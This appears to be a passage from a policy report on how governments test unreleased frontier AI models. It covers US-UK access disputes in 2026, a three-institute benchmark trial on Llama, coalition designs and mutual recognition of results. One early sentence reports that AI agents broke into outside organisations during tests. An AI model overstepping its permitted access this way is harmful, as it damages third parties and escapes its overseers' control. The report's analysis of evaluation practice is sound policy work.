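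This concern was more pressing in 2026 than in 2024, when the models the two institutes tested failed most apprentice-level hacking tasks. AI agents had since broken into outside organisations during tests. The day before Politico's report, it emerged that an Australian government website was among the targets.

Sharing a model with UK AISI is much less risky than releasing it. TIME reported in January 2025 that the institute's staff tested models on the companies' own computers and did not receive the weights. If that is still true, they could not lose or leak a copy of the model. They might learn about a weakness in an American system before the company had fixed it, but the two governments could agree on how to report such findings.

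The official also gave the simpler reason that the developers are American companies. The security reason will no longer apply once the Americans have repaired their systems, but the companies' nationality could justify withholding any model for as long as Washington wished.

A British government spokesperson replied that the risks "do not stop at national borders" and that no country could tackle them alone. British hospitals and banks use much of the same software as American ones, so a model that threatens one country's systems will often threaten the other's. If American agencies find a weakness and the software's maker repairs it for everyone, Britain benefits without testing the model. But Britain remains exposed, and may not know it, if the agencies protect only their own systems at first.

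The reply is a good argument for sharing test results. It is less conclusive about who should test first, because the US government could accept that the risks cross borders and still want a head start of a few weeks.

Even a short delay could deprive UK AISI of most of its testing time. If a developer had a model ready three weeks before launch and American agencies needed the first two weeks, UK AISI would have one week left, barely enough for its lightest tests. If the Americans needed all three weeks, UK AISI could not test the model before release.

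The two institutes avoided this problem in late 2024 by testing the same models in parallel. They could do so again and withhold sensitive findings until the affected systems were secure. This would address the worry that British staff might publish or pass on a weakness, but not an American wish for the US government to be the only one that knows about it.

### The October reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision, and that American developers could again give UK AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration. The Telegraph was the sole original source for this claim. Reuters, in an account of the report carried by the Straits Times, added that representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

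The next day, Narayan confirmed on the record that UK AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". The Indian Express reported that the institute was working with the US government and major developers. Narayan said he was "very confident" that it would be able to test the latest models "as a consequence of the conversations we've had". He presumably meant conversations with the Americans, since he was answering a question about access and had just mentioned Britain's long relationship with the US.

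Narayan's statement makes the Telegraph's report more plausible but does not confirm it. Argon is a Google model, but the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan did not list the other models or say whether UK AISI had received Argon before its release. British ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely, so there was no publicly acknowledged restriction for him to declare over.

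What is known about each model, and on whose word, varies:

| Model | UK AISI's access before release | Best public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos and Fable, spring 2026 | Yes | Minister's statement to the House of Lords |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | Director's letter; Cabinet Office spokesperson |
| Mythos 5.1 | No | Director's letter |
| Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Unclear | Unnamed sources on a request to wait |
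| Gemini 4 Argon | Under test by 12 October; earlier access unclear | Minister's statement |

The administration's reasons for the change are not public. Reuters interpreted the change as a softer stance on international AI safety work and noted that Trump's new AI task force had announced two days earlier that developers must report security incidents. Britain also had diplomatic reasons to press its case, as Prime Minister Andy Burnham had said in September that AI would be central to the country's G20 presidency the following year.

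The reversal may also have been smaller than it sounds, because a request to wait for American tests ends for each model when its tests are finished. The Telegraph's report would matter more if it means that developers no longer have to wait for those tests with future models. Narayan himself warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

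### The American institute's third name

CAISI changed its name during the same weeks. On 29 September Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", as announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). By 12 October the press was calling the institute the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change probably happened between those two dates.

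The order required federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their communications, websites and policy documents. Federal terminology should "reflect the transformative capabilities of these technologies", according to the order as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* reports that NIST then posted a notice that it was updating its communications "as directed". This is good evidence that the order caused the renaming. Replacing "AI" with "SI" in the old name would have produced the Center for SI Standards and Innovation, and the longer name keeps the acronym close to the old one.

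The order uses "superintelligence" far more broadly than researchers, who usually reserve it for AI that surpasses humans at practically every intellectual task. For now, the term has the same legal meaning as "artificial intelligence", which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that humans set, probably including ordinary spam filters. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, had 60 days to propose a new legal definition, but only Congress could adopt one.

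The new name has little direct effect on testing. The order does not require agencies to change existing contracts (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026), so CAISSI's agreements with developers could stay as they were. A copy of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* saved on 24 November still lists voluntary agreements, unclassified evaluations and opposition to burdensome foreign regulation among the institute's tasks. It names several American departments that CAISSI will coordinate with, but no foreign institute.

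A change in who runs the institute could affect Britain more. The administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information. About six months earlier, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had invited both men to help manage the institute. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. These details also come from unnamed officials, and neither the White House nor the department could immediately be reached.

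If the report is right, the office that reportedly asked companies to keep models from UK AISI also helped run UK AISI's American partner. Scientists at the two institutes might still work well together, but Cairncross would have a say in when American testers finished with a model and whether the British could then have it.

### Washington's consent

UK AISI's access depends on voluntary agreements with developers. The US government is not a party to these agreements, but in 2026 it could affect access in at least two ways. It imposed binding restrictions on companies in June and, according to Politico, relied only on a request in September.

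If American law bars Anthropic from supplying a model to foreigners, Anthropic cannot lawfully supply it to UK AISI, even if it has voluntarily agreed to do so. Only the US government could exempt allied governments.

A request has no such legal force, and a company could refuse it. But in June the US government had shown that it could block a product at very short notice, so developers had good reason to comply. Enikos.gr, relaying Politico's report, describes the companies as having to choose between withholding models from UK AISI and displeasing the White House. Anthropic may have had its own reasons for limiting Mythos 5.1, such as the model's relaxed safeguards. Given Politico's account, American pressure was probably part of the reason, but no one has confirmed this on the record.

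This dependence matters most for the models that Britain has most reason to test. The better a model is at hacking, the more UK AISI would learn from testing it, but the stronger the US government's case for keeping it within the United States. The institute might therefore keep routine access to most models but not to the few that pose new dangers.

Britain has limited means of reducing its dependence. A law could require testing of every model sold in Britain, but it would not cover one like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations. The British government is also investing £1.6 billion in domestic AI, of which £500 million goes to British AI firms and £1.1 billion to a hardware plan. Even if this eventually produces a British frontier developer, UK AISI would still need access to the American models that people in Britain use.

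UK AISI could also make itself more useful to Washington. enikos.gr calls it one of the best-resourced government testers in the world, and in 2025 the institute found weaknesses that American companies then fixed. If the administration withholds a model from the institute, it loses a second check on its own tests.

When UK AISI cannot test a model itself, CAISI could still share American findings with it under the 2024 memorandum, as far as US law and the developer's contract allow. UK AISI would then depend on American results, as US AISI depended on British results in June 2024.

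## The three-country trial and the prospects of a wider coalition

In the autumn of 2024, while testing unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI, US AISI and UK AISI ran a simpler trial with Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The three institutes gave public test questions to Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta that anyone can download. This fulfilled the promise the US and UK made in April 2024 to jointly test a publicly accessible model. The trial showed how easily competent teams can get different scores from the same model. It avoided most of the problems that other governments would face in joining tests of unreleased models.

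The trial was the first joint exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which was about to hold its first meeting in San Francisco. The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network is loose, and in its mission statement it planned to share results from members' own tests only "as appropriate". Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up institutes, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, but they are not members.

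### Three benchmarks and three ways of running them

The three institutes worked on the trial in October and November 2024 and described it in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. They chose three public benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it measures | Published scores |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Solving word problems in school mathematics | All three institutes |
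| SQuAD2.0 | Answering questions about a text, and recognising when the text has no answer | All three institutes |
| MMMLU | Performance across 14 languages | US AISI's findings only, without figures |

The institutes acknowledged that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably saturated, meaning that leading models already scored so high that the results gave little information about their abilities. The institutes accepted this because they wanted to learn how to run a test together.

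Their technical staff met every week and wrote down the settings they had chosen, including the maximum length of an answer and the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. They also used two software platforms, Britain's Inspect and the open-source toolkit Moonshot, which Singapore's institute has used in later exercises.

#### A fault in the mathematics test

On GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. US AISI and Singapore used the same eight examples, but Singapore's first score was 89.9%, while US AISI's was 96.4%.

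To find the cause, the institutes exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to two settings. One was how a program extracted the final answer from the model's reasoning, which can miss a correct answer in an unexpected format. The other was the limit on output length, which can cut a model off before it answers.

| Institute | GSM8K | SQuAD2.0 | Prompt for SQuAD2.0 |
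|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2%, corrected from 89.9% | 77.5% | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK AISI | 94.8% | 73.3% | No examples, basic instructions |
| US AISI | 96.4% | 82.7% | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

The correction cut Singapore's share of wrong answers from 10.1% to 3.8%, so the set-up had caused more than three-fifths of the model's apparent mistakes.

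The corrected British and American scores were close but still differed by 1.6 points, with standard errors of 0.6 and 0.5 points. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.8 points, or half the gap. UK AISI seems to have used different worked examples, which might explain the difference.

#### Different prompts in the reading test

The SQuAD2.0 scores differed by up to 9.4 points, this time because the institutes had deliberately written different prompts to see how much the prompt affected the results.

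The score, called F1, combines precision (how much of the model's answer is right) with recall (how much of the right answer the model included). Suppose the correct answer has four words and the model gives those four plus two unnecessary ones. Its precision is 4/6 and its recall is 4/4, so its F1 score is 2 × (0.67 × 1) ÷ (0.67 + 1), or 80%. Prompting the model to answer in as few words as possible can therefore raise its score without improving its understanding of the text.

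US AISI spent extra time on its prompt and also had the model reason before answering, so it is unclear which change helped more. The difference is almost as large as the 11 points that separated the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from its predecessor on US AISI's machine-learning tasks. The benchmarks are not comparable, but a government that compared its own score for one model with a partner's score for another could easily conclude that one model was better when the gap came from the prompt.

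The standard errors, only 0.3 points for the American score and 0.4 for the British, did not reflect this because they do not account for the choice of prompt. The institutes suggested showing this uncertainty by reporting a range of scores from several prompting strategies.

#### Languages

On MMMLU, US AISI found that the model did better in English than in any other language, and much better than in languages with little training material, such as Yoruba and Swahili. However, US AISI had written all its examples of step-by-step reasoning in English, which may have lowered the scores in other languages. Members of the network proposed working with native speakers in future, which a wider group of governments can arrange more easily than Britain and the US could alone.

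#### What the trial taught about repeating a test

The institutes concluded that they should settle more of the method in advance, for example by registering the design of an experiment before running it. They would also need to agree on how to report negative results.

The mathematics test also shows that to check a partner's result, a government needs a second score for comparison and access to the partner's code and logs. Singapore's 89.9% looked plausible, and the institute might well have accepted it if there had been no other score. Even with a second score, the teams needed each other's code and logs to find the fault.

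### Why an unreleased model would be harder

Because Llama was already public, the institutes needed no confidential access and had no launch date to meet. They could rerun the test whenever they found a bug. They still had to watch for small differences between copies of the model, such as differences in quantisation (storing a model's numbers less precisely to save memory).

The institutes wanted results for the San Francisco meeting on 20 November, but a delay would have harmed nobody. If they had been testing a model a few days before its launch, the developer might have received Singapore's first score before anyone found the fault.

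The tasks were also harmless, so the teams could show each other every transcript. Sharing transcripts would be much harder for tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons, or for private hacking challenges, which UK AISI did not report sharing even with US AISI. The trial is good evidence that three governments can reconcile their methods, but little evidence of whether they would trust one another with secrets.

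### The later exercises

The network has published two more joint exercises, and neither appears to have used an unreleased model:

| | Second exercise, February 2025 | Third exercise, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safeguards in ten languages | AI agents: fraud, leaks of sensitive information, and hacking |
| Models | Mistral Large and Gemma 2, both open-weight | Open- and closed-weight models, with names withheld |
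| Who ran the main tests | Singapore | Singapore for fraud and leaks; Britain, the EU and Australia for hacking |
| US listed as a participant | No | No |

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, in which the participants translated more than 6,000 prompts. Japan and Australia each repeated the test in one language. Safeguards were generally a little weaker in other languages than in English, and they were weakest against jailbreaks.

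The third exercise comes closest to the hacking tests of 2024, because it used the same 40 Cybench challenges. It also used a closed-weight model for the tasks on fraud and leaks, whereas both models in the hacking tests were open. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) do not name the closed-weight model in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, but they refer to its developer's statements about its language abilities, which suggests that it was already public.

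The participants again found faults in their own set-up. The agents ran into bugs in the virtual computers on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process produced almost no extra successes. Raising the temperature lowered the accuracy of "Model F" according to UK AISI's summary, but that of "Model E" according to the full report by Seah and colleagues, probably because somebody swapped the labels.

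The network does not seem to have published a fourth exercise. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 as a pair, and only after its release.

The American absence matters for any wider coalition. The US had not left the network, since the participants in the third exercise used CAISI's version of Cybench and CAISI hosted the network's meeting in San Diego in December 2025. But when NIST announced in February 2026 that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions, it did not promise any joint tests.

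### What a new member would need

A government that wanted to join tests of unreleased models would first need the developer's consent. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, warned that companies might be less willing to make voluntary agreements with an institute if they knew it would share the results more widely. Adding a new member could therefore reduce the access that existing members have.

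A wider coalition would also have to keep the model and the results secure. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, pointed out that leaked results could direct rivals or criminals to research they had not thought promising. Leaked test methods could help them bring out a model's dangerous abilities. The risk grows with the number of teams. To take an invented figure, if each team had an independent 2% chance of a leak during a test, the chance of at least one leak would be about 4% with two teams and 18% with ten. Good security could make the real percentages much lower. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, RUSI, a British defence think tank, maps the risks of different kinds of access and proposes ways to reduce them. It also warns against letting security concerns get in the way of safety-critical work.

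Skilled staff are scarce. Only three of the nine participants in the third exercise ran the hacking tests, while Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse the results. A small institute could still be useful. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to first identify the decision a test will inform, then start with light tests that show whether more work is worthwhile.

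The new member would then need a legal basis for exchanging what it learned. The US–UK memorandum covers only two institutes, and national law and developers' contracts override it. If every pair of members made its own agreement, three members would need three agreements and ten would need 45. A single agreement for the whole network would be simpler, but the members would have to accept one set of rules for handling secrets. Adan and colleagues suggested that only institutes with existing intelligence-sharing relationships should exchange methods for the most security-sensitive tests.

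To test American models, a new member would also need Washington's acceptance. In June 2026 Anthropic needed a letter from the Commerce Department before it could supply Mythos 5 even to some "trusted partners", according to Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). Even Britain, with its long record of joint testing, temporarily lost some of its early access that autumn. Its AI minister lobbied to get it back and said a summit with King Charles III had helped the talks, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Most governments would have less to bargain with than Britain. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) says that picking a side "does not provide an automatic shield".

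Time for testing could be short even if Washington agreed. An order Trump signed in 2026 directs agencies to reach agreements with developers for testing up to 30 days before a wider release, according to Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders*. A new member that had to wait for the American tests might have no time left for its own.

#### Australia

Australia has a reasonable claim to be the third member. It ran some of the hacking tests in the third exercise, and for the second its government drew on researchers at Data61, part of the national science agency, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). It also belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the US, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, so it already has secure channels and rules for exchanging classified material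 with both institutes. Those rules may not cover a company's commercial secrets, for which Australia would probably need separate terms.

In 2026 Anthropic extended access to Mythos Preview, a powerful model it had not released to the public, to organisations in 15 more countries. The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, welcomed the inclusion of the Australian government. This access was meant to help defenders find weaknesses in their own systems, and it came after Anthropic had announced the model. A developer might grant such access and still refuse an independent test before launch.

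Washington's acceptance seems possible but not assured. Kelly quotes a letter indicating that Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 within the US. If so, Australia did not get access to the model at release, despite its alliance with the US.

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has comparable technical experience. It was one of the three members that ran the hacking tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). Unlike UK AISI, the Commission also has the legal power, under the EU's AI Act, to evaluate general-purpose models and request access to them. But this power mainly concerns models on the EU market, so it does not guarantee a test before release.

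The same power could make developers more cautious. UK AISI is not a regulator, but the AI Office could use what it learned from a voluntary test to enforce the law. To win a company's consent, it might have to promise to keep testing and enforcement apart, and convince the company that it could keep that promise.

The EU also has no equivalent of the Five Eyes for exchanging classified findings, although it could restrict access to a few vetted staff. Washington's acceptance is probably the hardest condition to meet, because CAISI's tasks include guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. The EU therefore looks like a strong partner for developing methods but a difficult one for testing unreleased American models. Grimm argues in *Getting frontier access* that security institutes are best placed to secure reliable access for European governments. If he is right,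 national institutes such as France's or Germany's might get further than the EU's regulator.

### Three designs for a coalition

The network's ten members could organise tests of an unreleased model in several ways. The choice affects both how many teams handle the model and how many independent results they produce:

| Design | Teams with access to the model | Independent results on each subject |
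|---|---|---|
| Every member tests everything | 10 | 10 |
| A core of two tests and shares results | 2 | 2 |
| Each member specialises | Up to 10 | 1 |

#### Every member tests

People who value independence and legitimacy make the best arguments for this design. Thurnherr warned that institutes that avoid all duplication could develop a research "monoculture" in which everyone relies on the same methods. Adan and colleagues argued that broader membership would bring more money, more staff, and viewpoints that might reveal problems existing members had overlooked.

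Neither work proposes giving every member access to unreleased models. Thurnherr put such access, and any results shared before release, in her most sensitive category, which she thought the UK and US should share only with trusted allies, if at all. Ten teams would also compete for the developer's time in the last weeks before a launch. CEPA worries that companies could face a confusing mix of tests if each government developed its own standards.

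#### A small core tests and shares

Adan and colleagues proposed a tiered network. Countries with established institutes and strong cybersecurity would be core members, with full access to shared resources. Countries whose work was still at an early stage would be associates, with access to only some of these resources. Sharing test results would keep institutes informed even if only some had access to the models.

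The difficulty is deciding what the core governments may share with others, and when. Thurnherr thought sharing test results after a model's release could be acceptable case by case. Governments outside the core would then learn of a danger at about the same time as the public or later. The results would help them prepare defences but would come too late to influence the launch.

In a post for the network, Canada's institute argues for openness about a test's purpose and method, but would withhold sensitive material such as datasets on weapons and hacking or insights into jailbreaks. Under this rule, a core institute could tell an ally that attacks on a model's safeguards usually worked, but not how they worked. The ally would have to take this largely on trust because, unlike the three institutes in the Llama trial, it could not read the logs.

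#### Members specialise

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that one institute could concentrate on interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, while another concentrated on biological risks. *Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, similarly suggests that some institutes could handle incident response and others technical evaluations. Each institute could build more expertise in its own subject and rely on the others for the rest.

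The network already specialises in part. In the third exercise, Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks, and UK AISI led the work on hacking. But the Llama trial shows the danger of relying on one specialist. If Singapore had been the network's only specialist in mathematics, 89.9% could have become the accepted result. Specialisation also does little to limit access, because each specialist still needs to test the model.

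Combining the last two designs would avoid some of these problems. Members could write tasks in the subjects and languages they know best, and a small core with access to the model could run them. Kenya and Singapore did something like this in the third exercise, when Kenya wrote ten tasks about fraud and Singapore ran them. If at least two core institutes ran the most important tasks, one could catch the other's mistakes. The other members would have to trust the core with their private tasks, and the core would have to use some of its short testing period to run them. Both are much smaller demands than giving ten governments access to an unreleased model.

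### A coalition without Washington

Some governments are also looking at cooperation among "middle powers", countries with less influence over AI than the US and China. Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said in April 2026 that the UK would work with countries such as France, Germany and Canada on AI security, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). An unnamed policy advocate quoted in BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* (2026) claimed that some staff at American AI companies wanted such countries to "step up to the plate". This account is second-hand, and employees do not decide which governments receive a model.

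Chatham House thinks the next major advance in AI hacking is unlikely to come from outside the US or China. A middle-power coalition would therefore still need American consent to test the most important American models before release. By October 2026 Britain was seeking a wider agreement that would include the US. Prime Minister Andy Burnham planned to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Trump had said he would resist attempts to rein in the technology.

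Middle powers can already test open-weight models together, including powerful Chinese ones, without anyone's permission. They would get access to such a model only after its release, but they could run it on their own computers and share every log, as the three institutes did with Llama.

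## Duplicate testing, the burden on developers and mutual recognition

If more governments start testing unreleased models, each developer will have to support more testers in the same few weeks before a launch. Some of the extra tests would catch mistakes, but others would only repeat what another government had already found. Governments could avoid this repetition through mutual recognition, which means accepting each other's test results. The American and British institutes met only some of the requirements for mutual recognition in 2024, and the European Union's new rules for evaluating models do not provide for it.

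### What a test costs a developer

Neither the developers nor the institutes appear to have published how much money or how many staff hours a government test takes, but they have described the work it involves.

Staff time is probably the largest direct burden on developers. UK AISI asks for regular talks, and Anthropic was sometimes in daily contact with testers in 2025. This work is likely to involve the same people who have to finish the company's own tests before launch.

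The developer also has to prepare secure accounts and special versions of the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) recommends precautions used in other industries, such as temporary accounts that expire automatically and records of which files a tester opened, but warns that AI companies may have few staff who know how to set these up. A company that already has a helpful-only version for its own tests can reuse it, so supporting a second tester should cost less than supporting the first.

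Computing costs depend on the number of attempts. In the cybersecurity tests of o1, the two institutes gave the model ten attempts at each of 87 tasks, or 870 attempts in total. The American share alone could have taken up to 40,000 messages. This is probably a small amount of computing for a company that serves millions of users. It is not public who paid for it.

Lawyers must negotiate who may see the model, who may read the results and whether an institute may pass those results to another government. Charnock and colleagues expect common standards to shorten these negotiations.

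The risk of disclosure is harder to estimate. Testers who can see the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words may be able to work out its size and parts of its design, which are trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues also note that evaluators who work with several companies could accidentally pass knowledge from one to another. This concern applies especially to government institutes, because they test models from most of the leading companies.

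Finally, testing takes time before release. The EU's code of practice for developers treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but UK AISI had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. Testing delays a launch only if the model is otherwise ready. Testing earlier can avoid that delay, but it may cover a different version from the one released, as with o1.

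#### An illustration with two, five and ten testers

In this example with invented figures, a developer spends 40 person-days preparing a model and its documentation for outside testing, regardless of the number of testers. It spends another 50 person-days per tester on contracts, accounts, technical support and discussion of the findings. Each test lasts five business days.

In a shared test, one team examines the model and shares its findings with the other governments. For each additional government, the developer spends three person-days agreeing on what that government may see.

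| Governments that want results | Staff time, separate tests | Staff time, one shared test | Business days, separate tests in sequence | Business days, shared test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 140 person-days | 93 person-days | 10 | 5 |
| 5 | 290 person-days | 102 person-days | 25 | 5 |
| 10 | 540 person-days | 117 person-days | 50 | 5 |

Sharing one testing team saves about a third of the staff time with two governments and almost four-fifths with ten. The developer could also give the shared team 20 business days and still finish sooner than if five governments tested for a week each, one after another. Ten teams could all test in the same week, but the same few specialists would then have to answer questions from all of them.

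How much work developers save when governments share a test depends on how much of it must be repeated for each tester. If preparation took 200 person-days and each tester added only 20, sharing a test between two governments would cut the total from 240 person-days to 220, or about 8%. The burden on developers is therefore a weak argument against the US–UK arrangement, but a much stronger one against letting all ten members of the international network test every model.

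### When a second test is worth running

A second test is useful replication rather than wasteful duplication only if it could change a conclusion that people would act on, for example by adding a safeguard, warning hospitals or delaying a launch.

Even repeating a test exactly can be useful when the first score might be wrong. In the trial with Llama, the institutes found the fault in Singapore's mathematics score only because they had all run the same test. Once their corrected scores roughly agreed, another run would have been pointless, because no decision depended on whether the model got 95% or 96% of school mathematics problems right.

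When the first test has no obvious fault, the value of another depends on whether it has the same blind spots. Take an invented model with a 10% chance of having a dangerous ability. If the ability is there, a test has a 70% chance of finding it, and tests never raise a false alarm. After one test that finds nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous anyway is:

(0.1 × 0.3) ÷ (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9) = 3.2%

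Further tests that find nothing reduce this chance only if they could have found something that the first test missed:

| Tests that found nothing | Remaining chance of danger, independent tests | Remaining chance of danger, tests with identical blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 3.2% |
| 10 | Less than 0.001% | 3.2% |

Real tests fall between the two columns. The American and British hacking tests of 2024 used different tasks but the same general type of agent, so they were only partly independent. Most of the benefit comes from the second test, and the tenth adds almost nothing. Going from 3.2% to 1.0% is well worth a week's work if the danger is a biological weapon, but perhaps not if it is a poorly written phishing email.

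The rule also helps identify which partner should run the second test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the automatic graders in the network's third exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A second test in which Kenyan staff graded the Kiswahili answers by hand would therefore be much more likely to overturn a result than another English-language run with the same grader.

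UK AISI sees "immense and compound value" in approaching evaluation from several angles. It plans its tests in writing before a model arrives. If a second institute could read the plan, it could judge whether its own test might add anything. It could still be wrong, since some of the most useful results are surprises.

### What mutual recognition requires

A government that accepts a foreign test result relies on work its own staff did not do. To do so responsibly, it needs agreed methods, checks on each tester's competence, a common report format and agreement on how the result will be used.

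Agreed methods have to be quite detailed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that the institutes would have a standard if they agreed on the exact steps for evaluating a subject and implemented them in their countries' regulations. One way to test the level of detail is to check whether another team gets the same result. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) calls this reproducibility and defines it as obtaining consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

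A weak team can run even a good method badly, so governments need to check each other's testers. In other industries, national accreditation bodies inspect laboratories and accept one another's accreditations through international arrangements. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an assessment of countries' AI governance, counts participation in these arrangements as a sign that a country can recognise certificates across borders. But participation does not show that anyone in the country can test a frontier model.

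The network's joint exercises offer more direct evidence, but only for some members. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues found that Australia had run tests in both later exercises, but found no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any of the three. Both countries may be able to run one, but their partners cannot tell from the published reports.

A common report format would let readers see whether two results are comparable. Besides the score, each report would have to include the model version, the safeguards in place and the rules of the test, since even US AISI's scores for the same model differed between its two reports.

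Governments must also agree on how to interpret a result, or they could accept the same score and disagree about whether it was alarming. *Looking ahead Synergies between the EU AI Office UK AISI* (2025), a paper from the University of Oxford, proposes that the EU AI Office and UK AISI align how they set and measure risk thresholds, so that each could recognise the other's measurements.

The American and British institutes had made some progress on methods and reporting by late 2024:

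| Requirement | US–UK practice in late 2024 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed methods | Both used Inspect, and they advised each other; tasks and grading mostly differed | Partly |
| Checks on competence | Staff discussed methods and findings; neither institute published an inspection of the other | Not publicly |
| Common report format | One report per model, with separate national sections | Partly |
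| Agreed use for the result | Feedback to developers, but no thresholds or shared decision | Mostly not |

The institutes declined to certify either model, so other governments had no verdict to recognise. UK AISI had written shortly before that the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to give confident assurances that a system is safe. A third government could still have accepted the underlying data, such as the scores on hacking tasks, and drawn its own conclusions.

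### A precedent from chemical safety

Chemical regulators already work this way. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a system called Mutual Acceptance of Data:

1. Governments agree on how to test a chemical for a particular danger, and the OECD publishes the method as a Test Guideline.
2. A laboratory runs the test under the Principles of Good Laboratory Practice, which set quality standards for managing the laboratory and for performing and reporting studies.
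3. A national authority monitors the laboratory, and the OECD sends evaluators to check the authority's monitoring programme.
4. Other governments in the system must accept the data.

The duty to accept the data comes from a 1981 decision by the OECD's governing council, according to the OECD text *Mutual Acceptance of Data*. In 1989 the council added a framework for recognising each country's compliance checks, and in 1997 it opened the system to non-members. A government rarely has time to inspect every foreign laboratory itself, but the on-site evaluations described in *Good Laboratory Practice and Compliance Monitoring* let it rely on a foreign authority that other countries have examined.

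The system now includes 38 OECD members and seven other countries. The OECD, which runs the system, estimates that it saves around €410 million a year, up from an earlier estimate of €309 million, and says it reduces animal testing.

Governments have to accept the data but not one another's decisions. Two countries can accept the same pesticide study, and one can still ban the product while the other allows it. A similar arrangement for AI would avoid the hardest political problem, because an institute could accept a partner's test results on a model's hacking ability and still make its own judgement about risk.

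In other ways, AI models are much harder to fit into such a system. A chemical is the same substance in every laboratory, but a developer can change a model after the test, and a different agent or set of safeguards can change what the model does. The OECD can publish its methods for testing chemicals without making them less useful. AI testers have to keep some of their best tasks secret because models could learn them, so a foreign government cannot examine those tasks properly.

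AI testing also changes faster. Eight years passed between the decision to accept data and the framework for recognising compliance checks, whereas UK AISI's 2024 hacking tasks were already of little use for comparing the strongest models by 2026.

Inspection would also be more sensitive for AI. Governments in the OECD system mainly inspect laboratories, but for AI they would have to inspect one another's institutes, some of which work with intelligence agencies. The chemical model therefore best suits automated tests on non-sensitive tasks. Secret tests of models' biological or cyber abilities would probably still depend on close trust between allies.

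### How legal duties change the question

An institute that tests voluntarily can skip a test if it is satisfied with a partner's result. A regulator has less freedom because it may have to fine a company based on the evidence and defend the fine in court.

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model if it lacks the information to judge whether the developer is complying with the AI Act, or to investigate a serious risk at EU level. The European Commission's *Article 92*, which reproduces this part of the act, also provides for fines if a developer refuses access. Detailed rules for these evaluations took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

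The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows much deeper access than the British institute is known to have had. The Commission may ask for the source code, every level of access the company's own employees have, and the model's weights, which companies refused to give British officials. It can also require the company to switch off logging of the Commission's queries.

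The AI Office can test a model only for one of the reasons in Article 92 of the EU AI Act, and it may first discuss internal tests and safeguards with the developer. These tests may therefore be rare, but they may place a heavy burden on the developers involved.

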